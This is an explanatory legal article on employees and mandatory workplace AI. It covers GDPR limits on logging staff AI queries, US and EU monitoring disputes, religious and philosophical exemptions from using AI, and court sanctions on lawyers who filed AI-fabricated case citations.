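A German works council can block a system that logs employees' AI use, but many European workers have no elected body with that power. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, protects workers as individuals. The prompts and log-ins that a compulsory AI tool records are personal data, so an employer needs a legal basis to store, count or read them. Consent is one of the GDPR's six legal bases, and usually the weakest for employers.

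### What the GDPR counts as consent

Article 4 of the GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes. If an employer asks staff to consent to a log of their AI queries, the request must state the log's purpose, so agreeing to security checks does not cover appraisals. Staff must know what the log contains and that they can withdraw their consent. They must do something to show agreement, such as ticking a box, and continuing to work after an email about the log is not enough. IAPP's *Consent as legal basis for EU and U.K. employment* notes that withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it.

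A well-drafted form can meet most of the GDPR's conditions for consent, but it cannot make the employee free to refuse. Under Article 7(4), regulators and courts must consider whether a contract depends on consent to processing that the contract does not need. A job offer conditional on letting the employer mine the recruit's AI prompts for product ideas would therefore be suspect. Recital 43, part of the preamble that guides interpretation, adds that consent should not be a valid basis where there is a clear imbalance between the parties. It gives the example of a public authority but does not mention employers.

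The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national regulators, applies the same reasoning to employment in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020). It considers employees unlikely to be able to refuse their employer without "the fear or real risk of detrimental effects". It concludes that the legal basis for most data processing at work "cannot and should not be" consent. On this view, fear is enough to make consent invalid, even if the employer would never have punished a refusal, because the employee had no way of knowing that.

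The EDPB allows an exception when giving or refusing consent will have "no adverse consequences at all". Its example is a film crew working in part of an office. The employer asks everyone who sits there for consent to appear in the background, and gives anyone who refuses an equivalent desk elsewhere until filming ends. A comparable AI project might be one in which outside researchers study employees' prompts and never tell managers who took part. An employer cannot easily offer the same choice about a log built into a compulsory tool, because anyone who refuses the log must also stop using the tool.

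### Live lessons without the teachers' consent

The EU's highest court came close to ruling on a similar problem in a case about schools. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the German state of Hesse let pupils who could not be in the classroom follow lessons by live video. Pupils, or the parents of minors, had to consent before connecting, but nobody asked for the teachers' consent. According to the law firm Härting, the state could require its teachers to hold live-streamed lessons.

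The teachers' staff committee sued, arguing that streaming should require the teachers' consent too. The education minister replied that consent was not required because section 23 of Hesse's data protection law let employers process staff data where this was necessary for the employment relationship.

The administrative court in Wiesbaden doubted that section 23 complied with EU law. Article 88 of the GDPR lets member states adopt "more specific rules" on employees' data, but those rules must include suitable and specific measures to protect employees' dignity, interests and fundamental rights, with particular attention to transparency and workplace monitoring, among other things. Section 23 largely repeated the GDPR's requirement that data processing be necessary. The Wiesbaden court therefore asked the Court of Justice whether a national rule must contain those safeguards to qualify under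 Article 88, and whether a rule that clearly lacked them could still apply.

In *Hauptpersonalrat der Lehrerinnen und Lehrer* (March 2023), the Court held that a national rule does not qualify if it lacks the safeguards or merely repeats the GDPR's general conditions. National courts must disregard such a rule unless it provides a valid legal basis for processing data to meet a legal duty or carry out a task in the public interest. The Court said Hesse's rule appeared to add nothing specific, but left the final assessment to the German judges.

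The court did not decide whether the teachers had to consent, but it observed that the public-interest basis might cover the streaming, in which case the state would not need their agreement. Even a win for the staff committee might have achieved little, because the request for consent would have come from an employer that was also a public authority. Hesse's law accepted consent more readily than the EDPB does. Under that law, consent could be free if the employee gained a legal or economic advantage, or if both sides wanted the same thing. A bonus for sharing prompts would be such an advantage, but anyone who refused would lose it, which the EDPB could call an adverse consequence.

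The judgment matters to private employers because section 26 of Germany's federal data protection act is a similar rule. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, Judgment of 30 March 2023, C-34/21, Hauptpersonalrat der Lehrerinnen und Lehrer* assesses section 26 against the same requirements. An employer that logs AI queries cannot safely rely on a national clause that permits it to process whatever data the job requires. Nor can it rely on a works council's approval alone, because the Court held in *K GmbH* (2024) that agreements with staff representatives must also comply with the GDPR's basic rules.

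### Why PwC's request for consent was itself the fault

An employer can also get into difficulty by asking for consent, which Hesse had not done with its teachers. PricewaterhouseCoopers Business Solutions, a company in Greece that is part of the accounting network PwC, had employees sign a "Statement of Acceptance of Terms of Personal Data Processing", according to Bloomberg Law's *PwC's Data Practices Rejected in GDPR Rebuke* (2019). After a complaint that staff had to give their consent, the Greek regulator investigated and fined the company €150,000.

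The Hellenic DPA (2019) found that the company was really processing the data to carry out employment contracts, meet its legal duties and run the business smoothly. Each of these purposes has its own legal basis that does not depend on the employee's agreement. If consent had been the true basis, an employee could have refused or withdrawn it and made the company stop processing their data, perhaps even the data needed to pay them. The company would not have stopped, so the choice it offered staff was not real.

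The form also left employees unaware of the real legal basis, which affects what rights they have. They can object to processing based on the employer's legitimate interests, for example, but not to processing that their contract requires. The regulator found that the company had given employees a false impression of the legal basis, which made the processing unfair and opaque as well as unlawful.

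PwC had also asked staff to acknowledge that the data it held about them were relevant and appropriate. Under the GDPR, the employer must be able to demonstrate this. The regulator found that PwC had shifted this responsibility to its employees and had no internal documents explaining its choice of legal basis.

PwC Greece responded that, according to the decision itself, it had never forced employees to consent, monitored their communications or harmed any of them. That would not answer the main finding, because even if staff were free to ignore the form, it would have been just as misleading about what happened when they ignored it. An employer would repeat PwC's mistake if it made staff tick "I consent to the monitoring of my AI use" while planning to log everyone's use regardless.

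The fine was about 0.36% of the company's annual turnover, and the regulator gave it three months to correct its practices. The regulator took a harder line than the EDPB, stating without exceptions that consent in employment cannot be regarded as free. It also said that an organisation may rely on consent only when no other legal basis applies. The GDPR does not rank its legal bases this way, so regulators elsewhere may not go as far.

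### What employers must rely on instead

Private employers mostly have three alternatives to consent. One is contract, which covers data they need to fulfil the employment contract, such as the details required to pay someone (an example from Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Opinion on Data Processing at Work*). Another is legal duty, which covers records the law requires, such as tax records.

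Neither contractual necessity nor legal obligation fits an AI log well. The employer may need a user name to give an employee access to the tool, but it can employ and pay them without tracking how many queries they make each month. Some laws do require records of AI use, such as the EU's AI Act, which will require employers to keep the logs that high-risk systems generate automatically. But a duty to keep a log does not permit managers to use it for appraisals.

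That leaves legitimate interests, under Article 6(1)(f). The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) sets out the three parts of the test. The organisation must have a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the interests and rights of the people affected must not outweigh it. Public authorities cannot use this basis for their official tasks, so a ministry that logged its staff's queries would normally need a basis in public law.

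### The legitimate-interests test on a log of AI queries

Suppose an insurer in Dublin requires its claims handlers to use an AI assistant that records every query with the employee's name and the time. The insurer wants to use this log in annual appraisals.

An employer can easily show a legitimate interest in rating staff, because it may check whether they do their jobs well. But it must specify this purpose when it collects the data. If it told staff that a log was for investigating security breaches, it could not quietly start using the log to rate them, because the GDPR forbids processing that is incompatible with the original purpose.

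Necessity is harder to show. The insurer must have no less intrusive way to achieve the same aim, and managers can already judge claims handlers by their letters, their decisions and customers' complaints. A count of queries would add little. At MedTech, the Chinese company with the 200-query quota, total queries had no clear link to sales. If the insurer wants to measure AI adoption itself, department totals would usually be enough, although it might need names to find out who needs training.

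If the insurer can show that it needs the data, it must still weigh its interest against those of its staff. Queries can reveal what an employee does not understand, which drafts they abandoned and sometimes their private troubles. Because the tool is compulsory, staff cannot avoid creating this record, and the appraisal may affect their pay. The insurer could reduce the harm by keeping counts instead of full text, deleting them after a few weeks, and letting employees see and dispute their figures. If it keeps the text, some queries may reveal an illness or union membership. The GDPR gives such data extra protection, and legitimate interests alone cannot justify processing them.

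The result depends heavily on how the insurer uses the log:

| Use of the log | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Department totals, to decide how many licences to buy | Lawful |
| One person's queries, after a suspected data leak | Lawful if staff knew of the log and few people can read it |
| Named query counts in appraisals | Doubtful, because better measures of performance exist |
| Full queries read by line managers for appraisals | Probably unlawful |

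The last two results are predictions, but a French decision supports them. In December 2024 the regulator CNIL fined a property company €40,000, partly over software that took regular screenshots and treated time without keyboard or mouse activity as idle. CNIL pointed out that employees also work in meetings and on the phone. A query count has a similar flaw, because it misses the problems a handler solves without AI.

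Regulators' main guidance on data at work dates from 2017, before generative AI. Its criteria are whether processing is necessary, fair to employees, proportionate and transparent, according to Inside Privacy's *WP29 Releases GDPR Guidance on Data Processing at Work*. These criteria still apply because GDPR duties depend on the purpose, context and risk of a use, not on the AI tool itself, as Kadlecová notes in *How to track AI use and meet GDPR obligations effectively*.

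When an employer relies on legitimate interests, employees can also object under Article 21 for reasons specific to their situation. The employer must then stop processing their data unless it has compelling grounds to continue. An employee whose objection succeeded would be left out of the log but could still have to use the tool.

If software alone turned the log into a rating, the GDPR's limits on automated decisions could also apply, even if a manager signed off on it. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a case in which Uber deactivated four drivers' accounts after its systems flagged suspected fraud. For three of the drivers, the court found that Uber had not shown that its human reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

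### Proposed changes to the GDPR

These protections may soon weaken. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and other laws. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament will probably not settle its own until February 2027, according to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). The Parliament and the member states must then negotiate, so the GDPR has not yet changed.

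The Council's text includes a new Article 88bis, which would let organisations rely on legitimate interests to process personal data when they develop or operate AI. Member states had opposed this idea in April, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Cornelißen thinks the practice is already common but legally disputed, and that the article would largely settle the dispute in companies' favour. The privacy group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that the article would make such processing automatically lawful and let AI companies' profits override people's rights.

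Employers would gain most when training AI on their employees' work, since that is plainly AI development. An appraisal based on query logs is a less obvious fit. The insurer could say that the log is part of operating its assistant, but rating claims handlers is a separate purpose.

The Commission had also proposed a narrower definition of personal data. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council rejected it. Under that definition, a supplier holding query logs under staff numbers might have argued that the logs were not personal data.

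Another proposed change could make misuse harder to prove. Employees can currently ask for a copy of the data their employer holds about them, and Uber drivers used this right to learn how the company's systems affected their work. The Omnibus could let employers refuse requests made for purposes other than data protection, such as gathering evidence for an employment dispute. A study by Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec for the European Trade Union Institute, reported by Turki, applied the proposals to four past cases and concluded that workers would have found those cases harder to win. The institute is not neutral, but the concern is reasonable, because an employee who suspects that a low rating came from an AI log can hardly challenge it without seeing the log.

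### Recording staff in the United States

The United States has no general federal law that requires a legal basis for processing employees' data. Some states require notice of electronic monitoring, and California gives employees certain rights over their data. Federal wiretap law restricts the interception of communications but makes an exception for consent. Courts have often inferred consent when staff kept using a work system after a warning, which would rarely count as consent in Europe.

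An employee who objects may therefore have to find another legal ground. Glennis Von Sander-Timinski worked from home for Sutherland Healthcare Solutions in New Jersey. Her 2026 lawsuit alleges that the company told her in August that software called Sentinel AI would photograph her through her webcam roughly every three minutes, about 160 times a day. She feared the pressure would trigger her lupus, and her doctor asked for less frequent monitoring. According to the lawsuit, the company told her to accept the software, come to the office every day (a six-hour round trip) or lose her job. It dismissed her on 8 September (Tech Times UK's *Remote Employee Fired After Refusing To Be Photographed by an AI Tool* (2026)).

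These are her allegations, not a court's findings. In the case as reported, her lawyers accuse Sutherland of failing to accommodate a disability, a claim that a healthy colleague who simply disliked the photographs could not make. In the EU, the company would have to justify monitoring both employees, and their consent would hardly be freely given if the alternatives were a six-hour commute and dismissal.

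Meta has recorded its staff for a different purpose, which is to train AI agents to use computers as people do. In April 2026 it introduced the Model Capability Initiative, software that logs mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes on work computers and takes periodic screenshots. The company says that safeguards protect sensitive content and that it does not use the data for any other purpose, including performance management (Carolan, 2026, in *Meta's Worker Surveillance Tests EU Rules on AI and Labor*). The software covers more than 200 apps and websites, according to internal documents that Reuters reviewed and TechSpot described.

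Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that when an employee asked about opting out, the Meta executive Andrew Bosworth replied that there was "no opt out on your work provided laptop". After complaints about privacy and battery life, Meta let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and request exemptions. It still offered no general opt-out, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Isn't Scrapping Its Controversial Employee Tracking Programme*. One employee analysed the log files and alleged that the software also captured websites visited, clipboard contents and changes to code, but Meta's management disputed the accuracy of the analysis.

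Meta says the programme is for US-based personnel. Carolan and Platformer write that European law rules it out in Europe. They are probably right at present, given how much the software captures from people who cannot refuse. Article 88bis could strengthen Meta's case for introducing it there. The US programme may already affect Europeans, since a screenshot from an American employee's computer could include a message from a colleague in Dublin. OECD's *Meta's AI Employee Tracking Tool Raises EU Privacy Concerns* (2026) cites reports that the tool captures data about people outside the US.

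Finnish MEP Li Andersson, who chairs the European Parliament's employment committee, told Carolan that privacy law is "woefully insufficient" for this kind of recording. She argued that Meta is less interested in how individuals behave than in pooling workers' labour to train its systems. Even with perfect privacy safeguards, employees would still be helping to build software that might replace them, without extra pay or a say. A GDPR regulator could ask whether Meta needs to record each keystroke, but it has no power to order Meta to share the proceeds with them.

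Companies may also record freelancers in Europe who train AI. In October 2026 noyb filed five GDPR complaints in four countries against Scale AI, in which Meta holds a 49% stake. The group alleges that trackers from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook ran while freelancers worked on Scale AI's Outlier platform. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Scale AI has no base in the EU, so regulators may struggle to collect a fine even if they uphold the complaints.

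## Religious and philosophical objections: the exemptions won by Erin Maus and David Durman

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 can free an employee from having to use an AI tool, but only if their objection is religious. It forbids employers with 15 or more staff from discriminating because of religion, and since 1972 it has also required them to accommodate religious beliefs and practices unless this would cause the business undue hardship. In 2026 Erin Maus and David Durman both obtained religious exemptions from using AI without going to court.

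### Two employers that agreed

Maus is a software engineer at a technology and entertainment company in North Carolina. She asked for an exemption in April 2026 and her employer granted it in mid-May, according to Futurism. She is a Unitarian Universalist, whose religion has no fixed creed but affirms the inherent worth of every person. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that she argued that using AI conflicted with that principle and raised ethical and environmental concerns. The Unitarian Universalist Association had no firm position on AI at the time. Maus now writes and reviews her code by hand.

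Her example helped inspire Durman, a research administrator at the University of Kentucky who edits grant applications and works on compliance. He has been a Humanist for about 30 years. Humanism is an ethical outlook that does without a god and emphasises reason and responsibility for one's own choices. Palmer (2026), in *U of Kentucky Says Humanist Admin Exempt From AI*, refers to a requirement to use AI, but the university had only encouraged it. Durman told *The Chronicle of Higher Education* that he applied in case AI became mandatory later, according to Mollman (2026), in *Can you get a religious exemption from using AI at work?*

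Durman wrote to the university's Office of Equal Opportunity in late August, with help from a lawyer at the American Humanist Association. In the letter, he objected to "substituting automated machine processing for human presence, authentic listening, and personal responsibility", as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Man Granted Religious Exemption Against Using AI at Work*. He added in a public statement that AI threatens people's livelihoods, the environment and human creativity. Officials met him in mid-September and granted the request on 25 September.

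The exemption excuses Durman from "personally using AI", according to the association's announcement, *Humanist Secures Workplace Accommodations from Personal AI Use* (Beyer, 2026). He may still have to attend meetings that involve AI, work with colleagues who use it and submit documents through websites that rely on it. Software could still transcribe what he says in a meeting. A grant application he edits may also contain text a colleague generated with AI, and he would have to catch its mistakes.

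Golden (2026) noted in *U of Kentucky grants employee religious exemption from AI use* that the university decided Durman could still perform the essential functions of his job. The decision was easy because he was already doing the job without AI. A spokesman said the university may review accommodations as technology and jobs change.

No court ruled on either exemption, so neither sets a legal precedent and other employers are free to decide differently. Nugent's *The right to not use AI at work* (2026) describes both cases as little more than bosses and staff agreeing on how to do a job. The exemptions may still encourage other workers to ask for one, as Maus's case encouraged Durman.

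### What an employee must show under Title VII

If an employer refuses a request like Maus's, the employee can sue, and a court would first ask whether the belief is sincere. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, tells employers to assume it is unless they have objective evidence otherwise. Solowey, Steinberg and Evans (2026), in *Flashpoints In Focus*, suggest that an employer might reasonably ask more if an employee first complains that the tool is hard to learn and mentions religion only after hearing that it is compulsory. The three, lawyers at Seyfarth Shaw who advise employers, add that some employees now use AI to write their requests for religious exemptions. An employer could fairly ask about that, though people often fail to live up to beliefs they sincerely hold.

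The belief must also be religious, though the law defines religion broadly. Mehta (2026) reports in *Atheist wins “religious exemption” to get out of using AI at work* that the American Humanist Association's communications director compared Durman's case to conscientious objection in wartime. The legal definition comes partly from cases about the military draft. In *United States v. Seeger* (1965) and *Welsh v. United States* (1970), the Supreme Court sided with men who refused to fight but held no orthodox belief in God. The EEOC follows those rulings and protects moral beliefs that a person holds with the strength of traditional religious views.

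This definition excludes political opinions, personal preferences and some moral convictions. In *Fallon v. Mercy Catholic Medical Center* (2017), a hospital worker refused a flu vaccine because he thought it might do more harm than good and believed he should not harm his own body. A federal appeals court held that his objection was medical, not religious. An employee who objects only that chatbots make people worse at thinking could lose for the same reason. Durman had a stronger case because his objection was part of a wider view of how to live.

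An employee can have a religious objection to AI that their church does not share. "There is no organized religion that has banned AI," a lawyer says in HRD's *Can an employee refuse to use AI for religious reasons?*, but an individual's beliefs can go further than those of their religious leaders. Pope Leo XIV warned in a May 2026 encyclical that AI could threaten human dignity, but he did not tell Catholics to avoid it. Michael Naughton, who directs a centre for Catholic studies, thinks Catholics would be misreading the pope if they took his words as permission to refuse AI at work. Naughton may be right about the theology, but the law firm Stinson warns employers against rejecting a Catholic's request on that ground.

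The belief must then conflict with something the job requires. There may be no conflict if the employee is mistaken about the facts, for example if she objects to a tool because she wrongly thinks it makes hiring decisions. If the university had refused Durman and he had sued, he would have struggled to show a conflict, because no rule required him to use AI and nobody had punished him for avoiding it.

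Nugent also questions the conflict. Durman says he must take personal responsibility for his actions, but he could read an AI system's output and apply his own judgement. This is a reasonable criticism of Durman's ethics, but courts are reluctant to tell believers where to draw the line. In *Thomas v. Review Board* (1981), a Jehovah's Witness was willing to make sheet steel but not tank turrets. In deciding whether he could claim unemployment benefits, the Supreme Court said it was not for judges to call that distinction unreasonable.

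Once there is a conflict, the employer must look for an accommodation. The law firm FordHarrison suggests letting the employee do the work by hand, providing an alternative without AI, or giving a few AI-dependent tasks to someone else. The employer may choose among reasonable options, even if the employee prefers a different one. It would also have to adjust its appraisals so that exempt employees don't get poor ratings for low AI use.

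Finally, the employer can refuse if it proves that every workable accommodation would cause undue hardship. For decades this was easy, because the Supreme Court had said in *Trans World Airlines v. Hardison* (1977) that anything more than a trivial cost was enough. That changed with *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), the case of Gerald Groff, an evangelical Christian postal worker who would not deliver parcels on Sundays. The Court held unanimously that an employer must show "substantial increased costs in relation to the conduct of its particular business". Courts consider factors such as the employer's size and operating costs, but not colleagues' hostility to a religion or to accommodating it. The Court sent Groff's case back to the lower courts, and federal appeals courts are still working out how to apply the test, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Religious Objections at Work Emerge as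 New Employer Concern* (2026).

### The hand scanner at a coal mine

The nearest parallel to reach court involved a scanner that Consol Energy introduced at a West Virginia mine in 2012 to record attendance by reading the shape of each worker's hand. Beverly Butcher, an evangelical Christian who had worked there for more than 35 years, believed that using it would lead to his taking the "mark of the beast", which the Book of Revelation associates with the Antichrist. He was given a letter in which the scanner's manufacturer argued that the mark goes on the right hand or the forehead. The company told him he could scan his left hand, but he refused and retired.

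The EEOC sued on Butcher's behalf. In 2015 a jury found that the company had failed to accommodate him and had effectively forced him out. An appeals court upheld the verdict in *EEOC v. Consol Energy* (2017), and the total award was nearly $600,000, according to the National Law Review. The judges held that the company could not argue in its defense that Butcher had misunderstood scripture. The company also had a simple alternative, because it had let two workers with injured hands type their personnel numbers into a keypad.

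Solowey and colleagues warn that a company may similarly struggle to refuse a religious exemption from using AI if it has granted the same one for a disability, or if other staff quietly avoid the tool without consequences. Many workers in the WalkMe survey said they had bypassed their company's AI, which suggests that such avoidance could be common.

But the keypad recorded Butcher's hours as well as the scanner did, and Consol admitted that letting him use it would have cost nothing extra. Consol therefore lost even under the old rule, which favoured employers much more than *Groff* does. An AI tool, unlike the scanner, may do hours of work, and an employer that must replace that work has a better defence than Consol had.

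### How much an exemption costs

Solowey and colleagues give the example of a corporate paralegal who summarises company filings. They think an employer might reasonably refuse to exempt her from using AI if the task would take four times as long without it. Whether a refusal is reasonable depends heavily on how much of her job is writing summaries.

Suppose she works 2,000 hours a year and costs her firm $50 an hour, or $100,000 a year. Let *s* be the share of her hours that she now spends on summaries using AI. Each of those hours would become four without it, so the exemption adds three hours for every one:

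extra cost = 3 × *s* × $100,000

| Share of her hours spent on summaries | Extra hours a year | Extra cost a year | Her output if her hours stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 120 | $6,000 | 94% |
| 10% | 600 | $30,000 | 77% |
| 25% | 1,500 | $75,000 | 57% |
| 50% | 3,000 | $150,000 | 40% |

No court has set a percentage at which these costs become substantial. A firm that spends $500 million a year would struggle to call $6,000 a hardship. A small practice that spends $600,000 could make a good case that $30,000, or 5% of its budget, is one, especially if clients refuse to pay for four hours of work that rivals do in one. At 50% the firm would need one and a half more paralegals to do the same work, and most judges would probably accept that as a hardship even at a fairly large firm.

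These figures assume that the paralegal writes the summaries by hand. She could instead swap tasks with colleagues, who would summarise her filings with AI while she did the same number of hours of their other work. This would add almost no cost beyond the time spent organising the swap. It works if the team has enough non-AI work to fill her week. In a team of *n* paralegals with similar jobs, that means *n* × (1 − *s*) must be at least 1. Five paralegals could therefore accommodate one objector until AI-dependent tasks took up 80% of their time, while two could do so only up to 50%. An employer that refused an exemption because the work would take four times as long, without considering a swap, would have a weak defence.

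The extra work an exemption creates grows mainly as AI spreads to more tasks. At the 10% level, the paralegal spends 200 hours a year on summaries with AI and would need 800 by hand, so an exemption adds 600 hours. If a better model cut the 200 hours to 80, the exemption would add 720. However fast the model became, the exemption could never add more than 800. But if AI took over a second task of the same size, the original 600 extra hours would double to 1,200, and she would have less work left to swap.

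Whittney Barth of Emory University told Bloomberg Government that an engineer may be harder to accommodate than someone who uses AI only occasionally. Maus's employer did accommodate her, and she says she finished her coding tasks as quickly as a colleague who used AI. If so, the exemption did not reduce her productivity. But this is her own comparison with one person, and it may not hold as the tools improve. An employer that wants to refuse an exemption would need better evidence, and Solowey and colleagues advise measuring the loss of efficiency instead of just asserting it. The time staff spend checking and correcting the AI's work should be subtracted from the time it saves.

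The same lawyers tell employers not to promise an indefinite exemption, because an accommodation that is reasonable now may be an undue hardship in six months. An employee like Durman could therefore lose an exemption because colleagues have become much faster with AI, even if his own beliefs and performance have not changed.

### What a British tribunal would probably ask

British law protects some secular beliefs more explicitly than Title VII. Section 10 of the Equality Act 2010 covers "any religious or philosophical belief". The leading case on what counts as philosophical is *Grainger plc v Nicholson* (2009), in which an executive at a property company said it had made him redundant because of his belief in a moral duty to prevent climate change. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that such a belief could qualify, and it set out five criteria. Applied to an employee who refuses to use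 AI, they would probably lead to questions like these:

| *Grainger* criterion | Likely question about refusing AI |
|---|---|
| The person genuinely holds the belief | Do they also avoid AI outside work? |
| It is a belief, not an opinion based on the information now available | Would they still refuse if AI made no mistakes? |
| It concerns a weighty and substantial aspect of human life | Is it about human responsibility, or only about office software? |
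| It is cogent, serious, cohesive and important | Can they explain which tools they accept and why? |
| It is worthy of respect in a democratic society and compatible with human dignity and others' rights | Would acting on it harm anyone else? |

Durman would have good answers to most of these. He turns off the AI features in his Google searches, according to Osmonbekov, and he accepts autocorrect because, unlike generative AI, it does not take over his thinking.

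Many other objectors would fail the second criterion. In *McClintock v Department of Constitutional Affairs* (2007), a magistrate did not want to place children with same-sex couples because he thought there was too little research on how the children would fare. The appeal tribunal treated this as an opinion about the evidence, not a philosophical belief. An employee who refuses AI because it invents facts has the same problem, since better software would remove the objection. A belief can draw on evidence and still qualify, as Nicholson's did, if it also includes a lasting moral commitment.

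Meeting the *Grainger* criteria does not entitle anyone to an exemption, because Britain has no separate duty to accommodate beliefs. The employee would usually have to claim indirect discrimination and show that a general rule puts people who share the belief at a particular disadvantage. The employer could then defend the rule as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as faster service. A tribunal would consider much the same facts as in the paralegal example, including whether colleagues could swap tasks. Having to show a group disadvantage makes it harder for employees to win if hardly anyone else shares their belief. Title VII can protect a belief unique to one person, former EEOC chair Jenny Yang told Bloomberg Government.

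The belief must also be the real reason for refusing. In *Gray v Mulberry* (2019), an employee of the fashion company Mulberry refused to sign a copyright agreement, citing her belief in people's right to own their creative work. The Court of Appeal ruled against her because she had refused out of concern that the wording did not protect her own interests. A British illustrator who rejected AI mainly to protect her income might lose for the same reason, even if she sincerely believed that AI companies exploit artists.

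### Employees whose reasons are not religious

Imagine two engineers who refuse to use their employer's AI coding tool. One believes that writing code is part of a God-given duty to create. The other has reviewed code for 20 years and thinks the tool introduces security flaws. Title VII might protect the first, but in most US states the employer could dismiss the second, even though customers might think the second had the better reason.

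The legal philosopher Brian Leiter argues in *Why Tolerate Religion?* (2013) that there is no good moral reason to give religious conscience more protection than equally serious secular conscience. Giving it more protection also rewards people for presenting their objections in religious terms. Many people with no particular philosophy of life share Durman's worries about jobs, the environment and art, but they could not get an exemption by voicing them.

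The protection of Durman, an atheist, suggests that US law is less narrow than it looks. Yona (2026), in *A Win for the Human(ist)s*, traces his claim to critical thinking, one of the American Humanist Association's ten stated commitments. But an employee who values critical thinking just as much, and has never joined a movement or worked out a wider philosophy, still has a weaker claim.

Employers have also often excluded religious minorities, a history that people with other convictions mostly lack. Even apparently neutral rules tend to suit the majority, as when a business closes on Sundays but expects Jewish staff to work on Saturdays. This is a good reason to have accommodation law, but it applies less well to AI mandates. No majority faith shaped the rule that everyone must use a chatbot, and the rule can burden a secular objector as much as a religious one.

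A stronger reply is that the second engineer needs a way to make the employer test the tool, and protection from punishment for raising the problem, rather than a personal exemption. If the tool creates security flaws, excusing one person leaves everyone else's unsafe code in the product. Federal labour law gives some protection to private-sector employees who complain together, even without a union, but it generally does not protect people who refuse one part of their job while doing the rest. Lawyers and clinicians can sometimes point to a professional duty instead.

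That reply works for objections that evidence could settle, but it does not help an employee who thinks it wrong to use software trained on artists' work without permission, however well the software performs. The political theorist Cécile Laborde argues in *Liberalism's Religion* (2017) that exemptions should protect commitments central to a person's integrity, religious or not. This seems fairer than asking how closely someone's ethics resemble a religion. But employers would have to examine the private convictions of many more people, and some employers would do it badly.

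Employers could avoid much of this by exempting anyone whose refusal does the business little harm, without asking for the reason. "My exemption doesn't apply to other employees," Durman told Osmonbekov. But the university found that he could do his job without AI, and that would be just as true of a colleague in the same post who objected for political reasons.

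## Lawyers: who is sanctioned when a firm's AI invents cases

Lawyers can object to unchecked AI without citing a religious belief, because they already owe courts a duty to verify what they file. The duty falls on whoever signs the document, even if someone else chose the tool and typed the prompts. Since 2023 judges have caught many lawyers citing cases that AI had made up. They have punished some who did not know that a colleague had used AI, but in the leading American cases they have not punished the firms.

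None of the lawyers in those cases said an employer had made them use AI, but some firms push for it. In 2025 the British firm Shoosmiths offered its staff a shared bonus of £1 million if they sent a million prompts to Microsoft's Copilot within a year. The cases suggest how a court would treat someone who cited an invented case in a court filing while trying to meet such a target.

### Wadsworth v. Walmart: three signatures and one author

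On 22 January 2025, lawyers for a family suing Walmart and the company Jetson Electric Bikes over a fire filed motions asking the judge to keep certain evidence from the jury. They cited nine cases, eight of which did not exist. *Wadsworth v. Walmart Inc* (2025), from the US District Court for the District of Wyoming, explains how this happened.

Rudwin Ayala, of the national law firm Morgan & Morgan, drafted the motions for his supervisor, T. Michael Morgan. He uploaded his draft to MX2.law, apparently the firm's own AI platform, and typed requests such as "add more case law regarding motions in limine". He had never used AI this way before, and he did not check the cases it added. Morgan had suggested one point for the motions but did not see them before Ayala filed them. Taly Goody, who worked at another firm, did not see them either. Goody was local counsel, the lawyer who sponsors colleagues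 from elsewhere to appear in that court. All three lawyers' electronic signatures were on the motions.

Judge Kelly Rankin fined Ayala $3,000 and removed him from the case. The judge also fined Morgan and Goody $1,000 each, although neither had used the tool or read the result. Rankin found it understandable that Morgan had trusted an experienced colleague, but did not excuse him.

The judge applied Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, under which a lawyer who signs a court document certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments have a basis in law. The test is objective, so a lawyer who honestly believes that a case exists still breaks the rule if a reasonable check would have shown otherwise. In *Pavelic & LeFlore* (1989), the Supreme Court called this responsibility personal and non-delegable. A signer may get help checking but remains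 responsible if the helper fails. Morgan and Goody had made no inquiry, though even a quick look might have made them suspicious, because the invented citations lacked page references and full dates.

Under Rule 11, a firm must normally share responsibility for its lawyers' violations. Rankin nevertheless decided not to pursue either firm. Morgan & Morgan had shown that it trained staff not to use the software as Ayala had. After the incident, it also made users acknowledge that they must independently verify AI-generated information, and the judge would probably have ordered something similar. His decision makes sense if the aim is to prevent a repeat. But the firm spends almost nothing to display a warning, and an employee can need hours to do the required checking.

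### Johnson v. Dunn: the firm's policy protected the firm

Butler Snow, the firm in the Alabama case, had tried to limit its lawyers' use of AI. It was defending Jefferson Dunn, a former head of the state's prisons, against a prisoner's lawsuit. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama identified five false citations in two of the firm's motions.

Matthew Reeves, a partner, got the invented citations from ChatGPT and inserted them into drafts by William Cranford, a lawyer he supervised. Cranford corrected the grammar and typing errors, then signed and filed the two motions. He told the court that he did not normally check citations added by his supervisors. William Lunsford, who led the practice group, said he would not have expected Cranford to. Lunsford had skimmed one motion and had not read the other, but his name was on both.

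Since June 2023 the firm had required anyone using AI tools for research to get written permission from a practice group leader first and to check the results fully. Reeves admitted breaking this policy. Judge Anna Manasco released the firm without sanction because it had made reasonable efforts to prevent the misconduct. The policy made Reeves's misconduct more serious, because he had ignored repeated warnings.

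These motions concerned the exchange of evidence, which Rule 11 does not cover, so Manasco relied on the court's inherent power to discipline lawyers. That power requires bad faith or something equivalent. This helped Butler Snow, because she judged only the firm's own conduct and did not have to start from Rule 11's presumption of shared responsibility. But she found that Cranford's signing the motions without any attempt to check them was tantamount to bad faith, even though he did not know ChatGPT had been used.

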